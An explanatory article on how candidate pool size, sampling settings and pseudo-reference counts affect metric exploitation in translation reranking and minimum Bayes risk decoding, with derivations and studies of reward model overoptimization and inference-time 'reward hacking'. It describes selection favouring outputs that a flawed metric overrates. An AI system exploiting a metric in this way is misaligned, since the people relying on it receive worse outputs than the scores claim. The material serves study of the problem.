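# How candidate pool size and sampling settings affect metric exploitation in reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding

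## How a metric selects one output from many candidates

In reranking, a model generates several candidate outputs for the same input, and a separate scoring program picks the one to keep. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the top systems in recent competitions at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, used reranking either to choose their translations or to build training data. The scoring program is usually an automatic metric, a formula or neural network that estimates how good a translation is. Metrics make mistakes, so picking the highest-scoring of many candidates sometimes selects one the metric overrated instead of a good translation. How often this happens depends partly on the number of candidates and how the model sampled them.

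### Why the most probable translation is often a poor one

A neural translation model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes the source sentence and the tokens written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Writing stops when a special end-of-sentence token comes up. The probability of a whole translation $y$ of a source $x$ is the product of the steps:

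$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

*Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023) plots the next-token probabilities at one step of translating an English sentence into German, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The correct token was the second most likely, at 19.3%. All but five tokens had probabilities below 2%, but together these unlikely tokens accounted for 21.4%, so sampling from this distribution would pick one of them about one time in five.

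The model supplies probabilities, and a decoding rule uses them to choose a single translation. The traditional rule is to output the most probable sentence, known as the mode. Finding the mode exactly takes too much computation, so most systems approximate it with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step. Greedy decoding needs less computation than beam search because it takes the most probable token at each step without revising earlier choices.

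The mode, or most probable output, is a bad target. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, review earlier findings that the true mode is often too short or empty, and that searching harder for it lowers quality. For example, a good translation of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of about 0.012. An empty output needs only the end marker, so it ranks higher if the model gives that marker a probability of 0.02 at the first step. Good translations can also be worded in many ways, which divides the probability among them. Eikema and Aziz describe translation models as spreading probability almost evenly over a large set of candidates, most of them similar to one another and to human translations. Small differences in probability are therefore an unreliable basis for choosing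 among these candidates.

The alternative is to draw several outputs and choose between them by some other standard. The simplest way to draw them is ancestral sampling, which samples each token from the model's full distribution. A single draw tends to be worse than the output of beam search, but a large pool is likely to contain something better, which can be selected if the metric scores it above the other candidates.

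Human evaluation gives some support to selecting translations with a metric. Freitag and colleagues sampled 1,024 candidates per sentence in each of six ways, used a metric to select one from each set, and had professional translators mark errors in the outputs. For English to German, beam search averaged 1.36 error points per segment (the unit of text being evaluated, often a sentence). The six sample-and-select systems averaged between 1.04 and 1.26, and a human translation averaged 0.55. Selection beat beam search in all four translation directions they tested.

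### Two selection rules

The candidate pool is the set of outputs for one input, $C=\{h_1,\dots,h_N\}$, where $N$ is the pool size. Two rules for choosing from the pool dominate in translation, and *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) distinguishes them by the kind of metric each uses.

QE reranking uses a quality estimation (QE) metric, which is reference-free: it looks at the source and the candidate and needs no human translation. The rule keeps the candidate with the highest score $q$:

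$$\hat{y}_{\mathrm{QE}}=\underset{h\in C}{\arg\max}\; q(h;x)$$

Reranking is more generally called best-of-N. It takes $N$ metric evaluations, and each candidate's score is independent of the others.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a reference-based metric $u(h,r)$, which compares a candidate $h$ with a reference translation $r$. Ideally one would average that score over all the translations a human might write. Nobody has that distribution, so MBR substitutes the model's own. It draws $M$ samples $r_1,\dots,r_M$, treats each as a pseudo-reference standing in for a human translation, and keeps the candidate with the best average:

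$$\hat{y}_{\mathrm{MBR}}=\underset{h\in C}{\arg\max}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}u(h,r_m)$$

Scoring $N$ candidates against $M$ pseudo-references takes $N\times M$ evaluations. When the same samples serve as both, as they often do, the number of evaluations grows with the square of the pool size. With 1,024 samples, a single sentence takes over a million evaluations.

*Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) traces MBR back through speech recognition and statistical translation, and quotes a 2004 description of its output as a "consensus" translation, the one closest on average to all the likely ones. This makes MBR unlikely to select an empty output. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020), which ran MBR on 30 ancestral samples, points out that most metrics would give an empty sequence a very low average, however probable it is, because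 it is so unlike the other samples.

The traditional rule of choosing the most probable translation is a special case of MBR. If the metric gives 1 for an identical sentence and 0 for anything else, even a paraphrase, a candidate's expected score is its probability, so MBR picks the most probable one.

A small example shows the mechanics. The source is the German *Der Zug fährt um acht ab*, and the model has produced three candidates:

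- A: "The train leaves at eight."
- B: "The train departs at eight."
- C: "The train arrives at eight."

A and B are correct and C is wrong. All three also serve as pseudo-references, so $N=M=3$. With invented but plausible scores, the table looks like this:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
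| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

MBR decoding selects A without using a human translation. C lost because it differed from the other samples. If the model had misread the verb in most samples, the consensus would have been wrong too. QE reranking would have scored A, B and C separately against the German source.

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that has large language models compare candidates two at a time and keeps the one with the most votes. In the team's tests on the previous year's data, this clearly beat scoring each candidate on its own.

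### The metrics

Lexical metrics count overlapping text. Learned metrics are neural networks that their developers trained to predict human ratings. The ones that matter most here are these:

| Metric | Kind | Compares the translation with | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | lexical: word sequences, with a penalty for short output | reference | higher |
| chrF | lexical: character sequences | reference | higher |
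| BLEURT | learned | reference | higher |
| COMET | learned | source and reference | higher |
| CometKiwi | learned | source only | higher |
| MetricX | learned | reference; some versions need none | lower |
| xCOMET | learned | reference; can also run without one | higher |

The 2022 versions of COMET and CometKiwi learned from the same data, largely human ratings from earlier WMT competitions, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). The two metrics are therefore not independent, and they are likely to miss some of the same translation errors.

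Choosing within a pool also depends entirely on comparing translations of the same passage, which metrics do less well than comparing systems over a whole test set. In the 2025 comparison by Lavie and colleagues, metrics based on large language models were best at ranking systems, but older reference-based metrics, including chrF, ranked highest on single segments. The organisers found this surprising and could not fully explain it. The result may not hold generally, because the test texts were longer and deliberately harder than in previous years.

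Reference-free metrics can fail to detect that a fluent translation is in the wrong language, as Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) note in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. But when Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) tested whether copying the source would earn a high score from CometKiwi, in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, they found that copies averaged only 0.23, compared with 0.55 for human translations.

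### The human scales

Two protocols supply most of the human ratings. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark each error and give it a category and a severity. A formula then adds up the penalties. In the version Freitag and colleagues used, a major error costs 5 points, a minor one 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. Lower is better. (WMT prints the same penalties with a minus sign, so there −2 beats −5.)

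ESA (Error Span Annotation) is quicker. Annotators mark errors as minor or major without sorting them into categories, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100, where 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. Human ratings are noisy too. In the 2025 competition, the correlation between ESA annotators ranged from 0.17 for English-to-Maasai translation to 0.96 for English-to-Egyptian Arabic.

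### Metric exploitation and the evaluation problem

The selection metric determines which candidate is chosen, and the selection score is the value it gives that candidate. A held-out metric is used only to evaluate the chosen candidate.

Metric exploitation is the selection of outputs that score higher than their quality warrants because the metric errs in their favour. In the train example, "arrives" and "departs" appear in similar sentences, so a learned metric might treat them as close in meaning. If it scores C at 0.85 against A and 0.82 against B, in both directions, and the score between A and B stays at 0.80, the means become 0.88 for A, 0.87 for B and 0.89 for C. The selection rule then picks C, the mistranslation, because of the metric's error on one word, not because of a fault in the arithmetic or the sampling.

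A separate evaluation problem arises when researchers use the selection metric to judge the output it selected. The winner of QE reranking has the highest score in its pool by construction, so selection would raise the score even if the metric produced random numbers. Reporting that rise as a gain in quality is a mistake even if every selected translation is excellent. Poor selection also does harm outside evaluation, since a translation with the wrong train time misleads its reader whether or not anyone publishes a score.

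At WMT 2024, Unbabel-Tower70B, which used MBR with COMET, came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs but reached the winning group in the human evaluation for only 8. For English to Spanish, annotators gave it 88.9 on the ESA scale, compared with 93.4 for the best system. Kocmi and colleagues attributed the gap between the automatic and human rankings to the likely overlap between the metrics used for ranking and for selection. The automatic ranking overstated the system's quality, though it was still the best that any participating team submitted. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour systems that use QE reranking or MBR.

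Evaluating the selected outputs with a held-out metric only partly corrects for metric exploitation. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) generated 128 candidates per source with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, across 14 language pairs. MBR with MetricX improved the MetricX score from 1.58 under greedy decoding to 0.656. The score from the largest version of xCOMET, which was not used for selection, also rose, from 82.3 to 85.5, while chrF fell from 57.2 to 50.3. Human raters found, on six of the language pairs, that selection with a single metric did no better than greedy decoding. The xCOMET gain was therefore misleading, and the fall in chrF probably was too, since chrF penalises any wording that departs from the reference.

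This seems to conflict with the gains in human ratings over beam search that Freitag and colleagues reported a year earlier. The two studies used different models, metrics and baselines, and selection may have less to improve when the model is stronger. Kovacs and colleagues did get a significant gain in human ratings over greedy decoding when they ranked the candidates by many metrics and averaged the ranks, which suggests that the pool contained good candidates that single metrics failed to pick.

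A metric also stops being held out once someone optimises for it. For 2025, the WMT organisers added GEMBA-ESA, a large language model prompted to grade translations, partly to reduce the bias towards reranked systems. Kocmi and colleagues then found that some teams had used GEMBA-ESA as a reward in training.

Five settings affect how much room a metric's errors have:

- Pool size is the number of candidates in competition, and so the number of chances the metric has to overrate one.
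- The pseudo-reference count is the number of samples MBR averages over, and a small count makes each candidate's score noisier.
- Truncation bars some low-probability tokens from sampling, which keeps many of the long shots out of the pool.
- Temperature flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before sampling, making the candidates more varied or more alike.
- Beam width is the number of partial translations that beam search keeps at each step, and it usually limits how many candidates a pool built by beam search can hold.

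## Why the selection score rises faster than quality

Pool size is the simplest of these settings to analyse. Split each candidate's selection score $S$ into its quality $Q$, measured on the metric's own scale, and the metric's error $E$, which is positive when the metric overrates the candidate:

$$S=Q+E$$

A candidate can score high because it is good or because the metric overestimates its quality, and the two cases cannot be distinguished by score alone. Selecting the top-scoring candidate from a larger pool therefore tends to increase both its quality and the metric's error. How much each increases depends on the distribution of the errors.

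### Independent, bell-shaped errors

Suppose that, across the outputs a model might produce for one source sentence, quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, with the errors averaging zero. The score then follows a normal distribution too. Call its standard deviation $s$, and let $r^2$ be quality's share of its variance:

$$s^2=\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E),\qquad r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{s^2}$$

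The correlation between score and quality among these outputs is $r$.

In a pool of $N$ candidates, the top score lies on average $m(N)$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m(N)$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact integral for it:

$$m(N)=N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

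Here $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $x$. The integrand covers the case where one draw lands at $x$ and the other $N-1$ fall below it. QE reranking thus raises the selection score by $s\,m(N)$ on average.

Quality rises by less. When quality and error are independent normals, the average quality of the candidates with a given score is a straight line in that score, with slope $r^2$. If $r^2$ is 0.25, a candidate that scores 10 points above average is on average only 2.5 points better. The selection rule looks at nothing but scores, so the same line applies to the winner:

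$$\text{score gain}=s\,m(N),\qquad \text{quality gain}=r^2\,s\,m(N)$$

The difference, $(1-r^2)\,s\,m(N)$, is the winner's average error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the straight-line relation and show that it also holds approximately for small, bounded errors of any shape. They call this difference regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

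With invented values of $s=10$ points and $r^2=0.25$, the gains are:

| Pool size $N$ | $m(N)$ | Score gain | Quality gain | Winner's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 17.7 | 4.4 | 13.2 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 23.4 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 28.3 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 32.5 | 8.1 | 24.4 |

The score gain is four times the quality gain at every pool size, but the gap between them in points more than triples from the top row to the bottom row.

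Both gains slow as the pool grows. Each fourfold increase in the pool adds less to $m(N)$ than the one before: 0.74, then 0.58, 0.48 and 0.42. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the classical result that $m(N)$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ and approaches it as $N$ grows. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a more convenient approximation, $m(N)\approx(0.2069\ln\ln N+0.942)^4$. By that formula, it takes about 2,800 candidates to double the quality gain from 16.

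Under these assumptions, quality never falls as $N$ grows, because $m(N)$ never decreases. If we drop independence but keep joint normality, the slope becomes $\mathrm{Cov}(Q,S)/s^2$. This slope can be negative if the metric overrates poor outputs strongly enough, in which case every added candidate lowers quality. But the slope is the same at every score, so the model cannot produce quality that first rises with $N$ and then falls.

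The other settings also act through $s$ and $r^2$. Freer sampling can raise $s$ by making candidates more varied, and averaging over more pseudo-references in MBR decoding raises $r^2$ by reducing the error's variance.

### A rare class of overrated outputs

Quality can rise and then fall only if the metric's errors are worse among the very top scores than elsewhere. The simplest cause is a rare kind of bad output that scores very highly on the metric, such as a fluent sentence that has little to do with the source.

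Suppose each draw has a small probability $p$ of being such an output. The probability that a pool contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p=0.001$, this probability is 1.6% for 16 candidates, 12% for 128 and 64% for 1,024. Cutting $p$ to 0.0001 lowers it to about 10% for 1,024 candidates. While $Np$ is small, the probability is close to $Np$, so it can be reduced either by truncation, which lowers $p$, or by a smaller pool, which lowers $N$. However, a smaller pool also loses good candidates, and truncation helps only if the bad outputs depend on the unlikely tokens it removes.

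The two models fit together. Keep $s=10$ and $r^2=0.25$ for ordinary candidates, and suppose that an overrated output wins whenever the pool contains one and is 50 points worse than the average draw. The expected change in quality, compared with a single ordinary draw, is

$$(1-p)^N\,r^2 s\,m(N)\;-\;50\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^N\bigr]$$

| Pool size $N$ | No overrated outputs | $p=0.0001$ | $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
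| 4 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.4 |
| 16 | +4.4 | +4.3 | +3.6 |
| 64 | +5.9 | +5.5 | +2.4 |
| 256 | +7.1 | +5.6 | −5.8 |
| 1,024 | +8.1 | +2.5 | −29.1 |

Quality peaks at about 20 candidates when $p$ is 0.001 and at about 150 when $p$ is 0.0001. The selection score rises with $N$ in every column because adding candidates to a pool cannot lower its maximum, so the score doesn't show when quality starts to fall. These figures assume the worst case, in which a bad output wins whenever it is in the pool. If only some bad outputs would outscore the rest of the pool, $p$ should count only those.

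Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Whether or Where?*. If two metrics behave identically except on the top-scoring fraction $\delta$ of outputs, the expected quality of their selections from $N$ candidates can differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^N$ times the range of possible quality. This is the expression above with $\delta$ in place of $p$. A fault confined to the top thousandth of scores therefore has little effect until the pool approaches a thousand candidates. The bound also implies that no experiment with pools of a given size can rule out a fall in quality at larger sizes.

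### Distance from the base model

Researchers often describe the strength of selection by how far it moves the output distribution from the model's own, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that a single draw produces $y$, and $\pi_N(y)$ is the probability that best-of-$N$ selects $y$, the divergence is the average of $\log\bigl(\pi_N(y)/\pi(y)\bigr)$ over the selected outputs.

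For best-of-$N$ it has a standard formula. Rank all possible outputs by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single draw has a uniformly random rank $u$. The best of $N$ draws has rank density $Nu^{N-1}$, because one draw must land at $u$ and the others below it. The average of $\log u$ under that density is $-1/N$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N+(N-1)\left(-\frac1N\right)=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

| Pool size $N$ | KL | $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ | $m(N)/\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ |
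|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.30 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.33 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 1.33 |

The formula does not depend on the metric. Selecting by random numbers moves the distribution as far as selecting by a perfect metric, so the divergence measures how strong the selection is, not how much it helps.

The derivation assumes that candidates never tie, which requires so many possible outputs that the model never produces the same one twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which earlier papers treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. If no single output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, so it is nearly exact while $N^2\delta$ is far below 1. In their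 counterexample, a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as $N$ increases.

Translating short sentences can also break the condition. Suppose the metric's top-scoring translation has twenty tokens, each with probability 0.8, so its total probability is about 0.012. A pool of 1,024 samples will almost certainly contain that translation, and reranking will select it. The divergence then levels off at $\log(1/0.012)$, or about 4.4, whereas the formula gives 5.9.

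The last column of the table is nearly constant, so under the normal model the gains in both score and quality are nearly linear in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Any clear downward bend in a measured quality curve is evidence against the model.

### The curve that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues looked for that bend in 2022, using reward models. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer, and it serves as the selection metric in best-of-$N$ for chatbots. Human ratings for very large pools would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores "gold". They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, kept a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion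 parameters then answered general instructions, a small reward model picked the best of $N$ answers, and the gold model scored the selected answer.

Writing $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and setting the gold score of an average single draw to zero, they found that this curve fitted the results:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The team chose the form from pools of up to 1,000 and then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, where it still fitted well. The $\alpha$ term is the straight line of the normal model, and $\beta$ supplies the bend. The slope $\alpha-2\beta d$ reaches zero at

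$$d=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

so the gold score peaks there, at a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$.

The corresponding pool sizes are large, because $N$ grows exponentially with the divergence. If the peak is at $N=256$, a reward model with $\beta$ just 10% smaller peaks at about 750. The curve also falls slowly after the peak, returning to zero at twice the peak's $d$, or four times its KL. For a peak at 256, that is over 200 million candidates. In the rare-error table, by contrast, the whole gain at $p=0.001$ was gone before the pool reached 256. The fitted curve averages over many prompts and many kinds of reward-model error, so it may not resemble the curve for a metric with one severe fault.

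Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$. More training data also improved the gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the study as its closest predecessor and notes that the study found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

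Gao and colleagues saw that independent normal errors could not make quality fall. They attributed most of $\beta$ to selection pushing outputs outside the range of the reward model's training data. A reward model might learn, for example, to score longer answers higher, and continue to do so at lengths where adding more text no longer improves the answer.

In one of their examples, a 12-million-parameter reward model selected answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, it selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 candidates, it selected an answer about tornadoes, which had a selection score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The gold model was therefore open to exploitation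 too, and the measured curves don't show any errors it shared with the smaller models. The authors name the gap between their labels and what people actually want as the study's main limitation.

### Worst-case guarantees

Later work replaced the fitted curve with proofs. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) asked how far best-of-$N$ can fall short of a good comparison policy when only the metric's average squared error on single draws, $\eta^2$, is known.

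Part of the reason is that a larger pool allows larger metric errors on the selected outputs. Drawing $N$ candidates gives any particular output $N$ chances to appear, so best-of-$N$ can make it at most $N$ times as likely as it was in a single draw. If the metric's average squared error on a single draw is $\eta^2$, its average squared error on selected outputs is therefore at most $N\eta^2$, and the average size of the error is at most $\sqrt N\,\eta$.

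Another part shrinks with the pool, because small pools may contain nothing good. It depends on the model's coverage $C$, a number that is high when the model seldom produces the outputs one would want. If the comparison policy draws only from the best fiftieth of the model's outputs, for instance, $C$ is 50. With $R$ as the highest possible quality, and once $N$ is large enough relative to $C$, the shortfall is at most a constant times

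$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\eta)}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\eta$$

If we ignore the logarithm, the pool size that minimises this sum scales as $(C/\eta)^{2/3}$, and the shortfall at that size scales as $\eta^{2/3}$. For a metric with an eighth of the error, the best pool is therefore about four times as large, and the shortfall is about a quarter as large.

Huang and colleagues also construct cases where best-of-$N$ does this badly even with the ideal pool size, although a better selection rule could bring the shortfall down in proportion to $\eta$. Their proposed rule, InferenceTimePessimism, sets a cutoff, rejects every candidate below it, and accepts those above it with a probability proportional to how far their scores exceed it. For a fixed degree of caution, its guarantee does not get worse as $N$ grows.

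These bounds describe worst cases, so quality need not fall when a bound rises with $N$. Under the normal model, for example, $\eta$ is also positive, yet quality never falls. Whether quality falls depends on where the errors are, which an average over single draws cannot show.

### Which errors cause a fall

Gui and colleagues put the location of the errors at the centre. Let $q(u)$ be the average quality of outputs at score rank $u$, with 1 as the top rank. The expected quality of the winner is then

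$$V(N)=\int_0^1 q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

As $N$ grows, the weight $Nu^{N-1}$ concentrates near $u=1$. With 64 candidates, about half of it lies in the top 1% of scores. A metric can rank outputs well overall and still rank them poorly in this range, because average accuracy depends mostly on ranks that a large pool rarely selects. $V(N)$ can fall only if $q(u)$ decreases over some range of $u$.

For independent errors and a quality scale with a fixed maximum, they prove that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become unlikely:

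| Error distribution | Large errors become unlikely | Expected quality as $N$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | faster than exponentially | approaches the best possible |
| Laplace | exponentially | levels off above the average draw but below the best |
| Student's t, Pareto, log-normal | more slowly than exponentially | eventually returns to that of an average draw |

An output can get an extreme score through high quality, a large error, or some of both. If errors are normally distributed, an error slightly larger than an already large one is much less likely, so the highest scores tend to come from outputs that are also high quality. For error distributions whose tails fall most slowly, a slightly larger error is almost as likely. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and selecting the top score from a huge pool is no better than picking at random.

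Selecting the highest-scoring candidate can give lower expected quality than a single random draw if the metric's errors are larger among poor outputs. This can happen even when the errors are normally distributed, because the highest scores come from the outputs with the widest spread of errors. In simulations of this case, quality fell even with a metric whose rank accuracy was 0.828.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out the same effect for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. They treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose correct answers have scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, incorrect ones have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, and both are normal. In a small pool the means matter most, and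 in a large pool the spreads do. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The two maxima draw level at roughly

$$N^{*}=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

$N^*$ is the point where the two maxima cross, which is not exactly where accuracy peaks. It is very sensitive to the standard deviations. When the means differ by 1, a difference of 0.4 between the standard deviations gives an $N^*$ of about 23, and a difference of 0.3 gives about 260. Estimating the standard deviations from a modest sample could easily make the estimate of $N^*$ wrong by a factor of ten.

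### How often quality can turn

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways in which quality can respond to a growing pool. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They call the rise and fall reward hacking, and the pool size at its peak the hacking threshold. With $q(u)$ as above, the threshold solves

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

which sets the slope of $V(N)$ to zero. Solving it requires true quality ratings for a sample of outputs, since the selection scores alone do not determine $q(u)$.

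Their theorem says that expected quality has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, which is too strong. Suppose outputs are bad (quality 0) below the 50th percentile of score, good (quality 1) from the 50th to the 99th, bad from the 99th to the 99.99th, and good above that. Expected quality is then 0.49 for a single draw, 0.92 for 8 candidates, 0.06 for 500 and almost 1 for 100,000, so it has at least two turning points. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result that holds in general, that $V(N)$ has no more turning points than $q(u)$. A single peak is a reasonable guess for a metric with only one kind of fault among its highest scores, but a measured fall in quality does not prove that a still larger pool would be worse.

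### Evidence from real reward models

It is easy to design an experiment in which true quality falls as $N$ grows. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and set true quality equal to the reward model's score, except in the top range of scores, where they reversed the relation. The quality of best-of-$N$ outputs eventually fell as $N$ increased. They then trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, flipping a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between human raters. They also found quality rising and then falling in these experiments, although they had not built that pattern in.

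Results are mixed for reward models that other developers had already trained. Huang and colleagues tested four on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, using the language model Phi-3-Mini to generate 8,192 candidates per problem. With the smallest reward model, plain best-of-$N$ lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while their cautious rule left accuracy about the same. With the other three, plain best-of-$N$ raised accuracy by 4% to 13% even with this many candidates, and with the best of them it did slightly better than the cautious rule.

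Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, making 65 combinations, with 32 responses per prompt. In six combinations, the responses with scores in the top eighth were worse than average. All six were on the same Python programming benchmark; the other four tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction-following. One of those six reward models gave its best accuracy with 2 candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the second candidate onwards, and the loss reached between 7.6 and 17.1 points with 32. Ordinary rank accuracy was almost as good as their measure of the top scores at predicting where a smaller pool would help, so the failures in these pools mostly came from reward models that ranked code poorly in general. Pools of 32 could hardly have exposed a rarer fault, because a flaw in the top thousandth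 of scores would affect only about 3% of selections at that size.

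## Candidates and pseudo-references in MBR decoding

Best-of-$N$ has one pool size, but MBR decoding has two: the number of candidates, $N$, and the number of pseudo-references, $M$. Most systems use the same samples for both, so $N$ and $M$ grow together, though the method doesn't require this. Eikema and Aziz describe the candidate set and the average score as two independent approximations. The candidate set approximates all the translations the system could output, and a candidate's average score over the pseudo-references approximates its expected score under the model's distribution. Adding candidates therefore widens the search, while adding pseudo-references only makes each candidate's average more precise.

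### What averaging removes and what it leaves

An MBR average depends on which pseudo-references the model happened to draw. If a candidate's scores against individual pseudo-references have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $M$ independent ones has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt M}$$

If a candidate's scores against the pseudo-references have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their mean is 5 points with 4 pseudo-references, 1.8 with 32 and 0.6 with 256. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pseudo-references.

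Only some of this error affects the choice. The score of candidate $h$ against pseudo-reference $r_m$ splits into four parts:

$$u(h,r_m)=Q_h+E_h+g_m+z_{hm}$$

Here $Q_h$ is the candidate's quality, and $E_h$ is its average error against all the pseudo-references the model could produce. $g_m$ is the amount by which $r_m$ raises or lowers every candidate's score alike, and $z_{hm}$ is the remainder. Every candidate is scored against the same pseudo-references, so $g_m$ shifts all the averages equally and cannot change which candidate wins. As $M$ grows, the average of $z_{hm}$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$, but $E_h$ stays the same.

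In the earlier train example, MBR decoding selected the mistranslation because of the metric's error on one word. If the model drew 3,000 pseudo-references instead of three, with 1,000 copies of each sentence, the averages would be the same and MBR decoding would still select the mistranslation. A larger sample also doesn't help if most of the model's translations get the source's meaning wrong.

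The normal model from the previous section puts numbers on this. Suppose that $Q_h$ and $E_h$ each have a standard deviation of 5 points across candidates, that $z_{hm}$ has one of 10, and that all of them are independent. With 256 candidates, the winner's lead over an average candidate then comes from three sources:

| $M$ | Quality | Persistent error | Sampling luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
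| 32 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| 256 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

When only $M$ grows, chance has less effect on which candidate wins, while quality and the metric's fixed errors have more. The selection metric and held-out metrics should therefore tend to improve together, up to the limit reached when chance no longer affects the choice. Under the normal model, raising $N$ has no such limit, and it multiplies all three columns by the same factor.

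### How quickly the averages settle

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, proved a bound on how far MBR can fall short of the best possible choice. They measure the shortfall, or regret, by the expected metric score against human translations, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $n$ samples serve as both candidates and pseudo-references, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

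$$\text{regret}\le 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{36\sqrt{d\log d}}{n}+2W$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in the metric's sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning), and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution of translations and the human one. Quadrupling $n$ halves the first term. $W$ does not depend on $n$, so a model whose translations are distributed differently from human ones has some regret at any sample size. Ichihara and colleagues also derive a version for an imperfect metric, which adds a term proportional to the metric's error. This term doesn't shrink with $n$ either, and it plays the same role as $E_h$ above.

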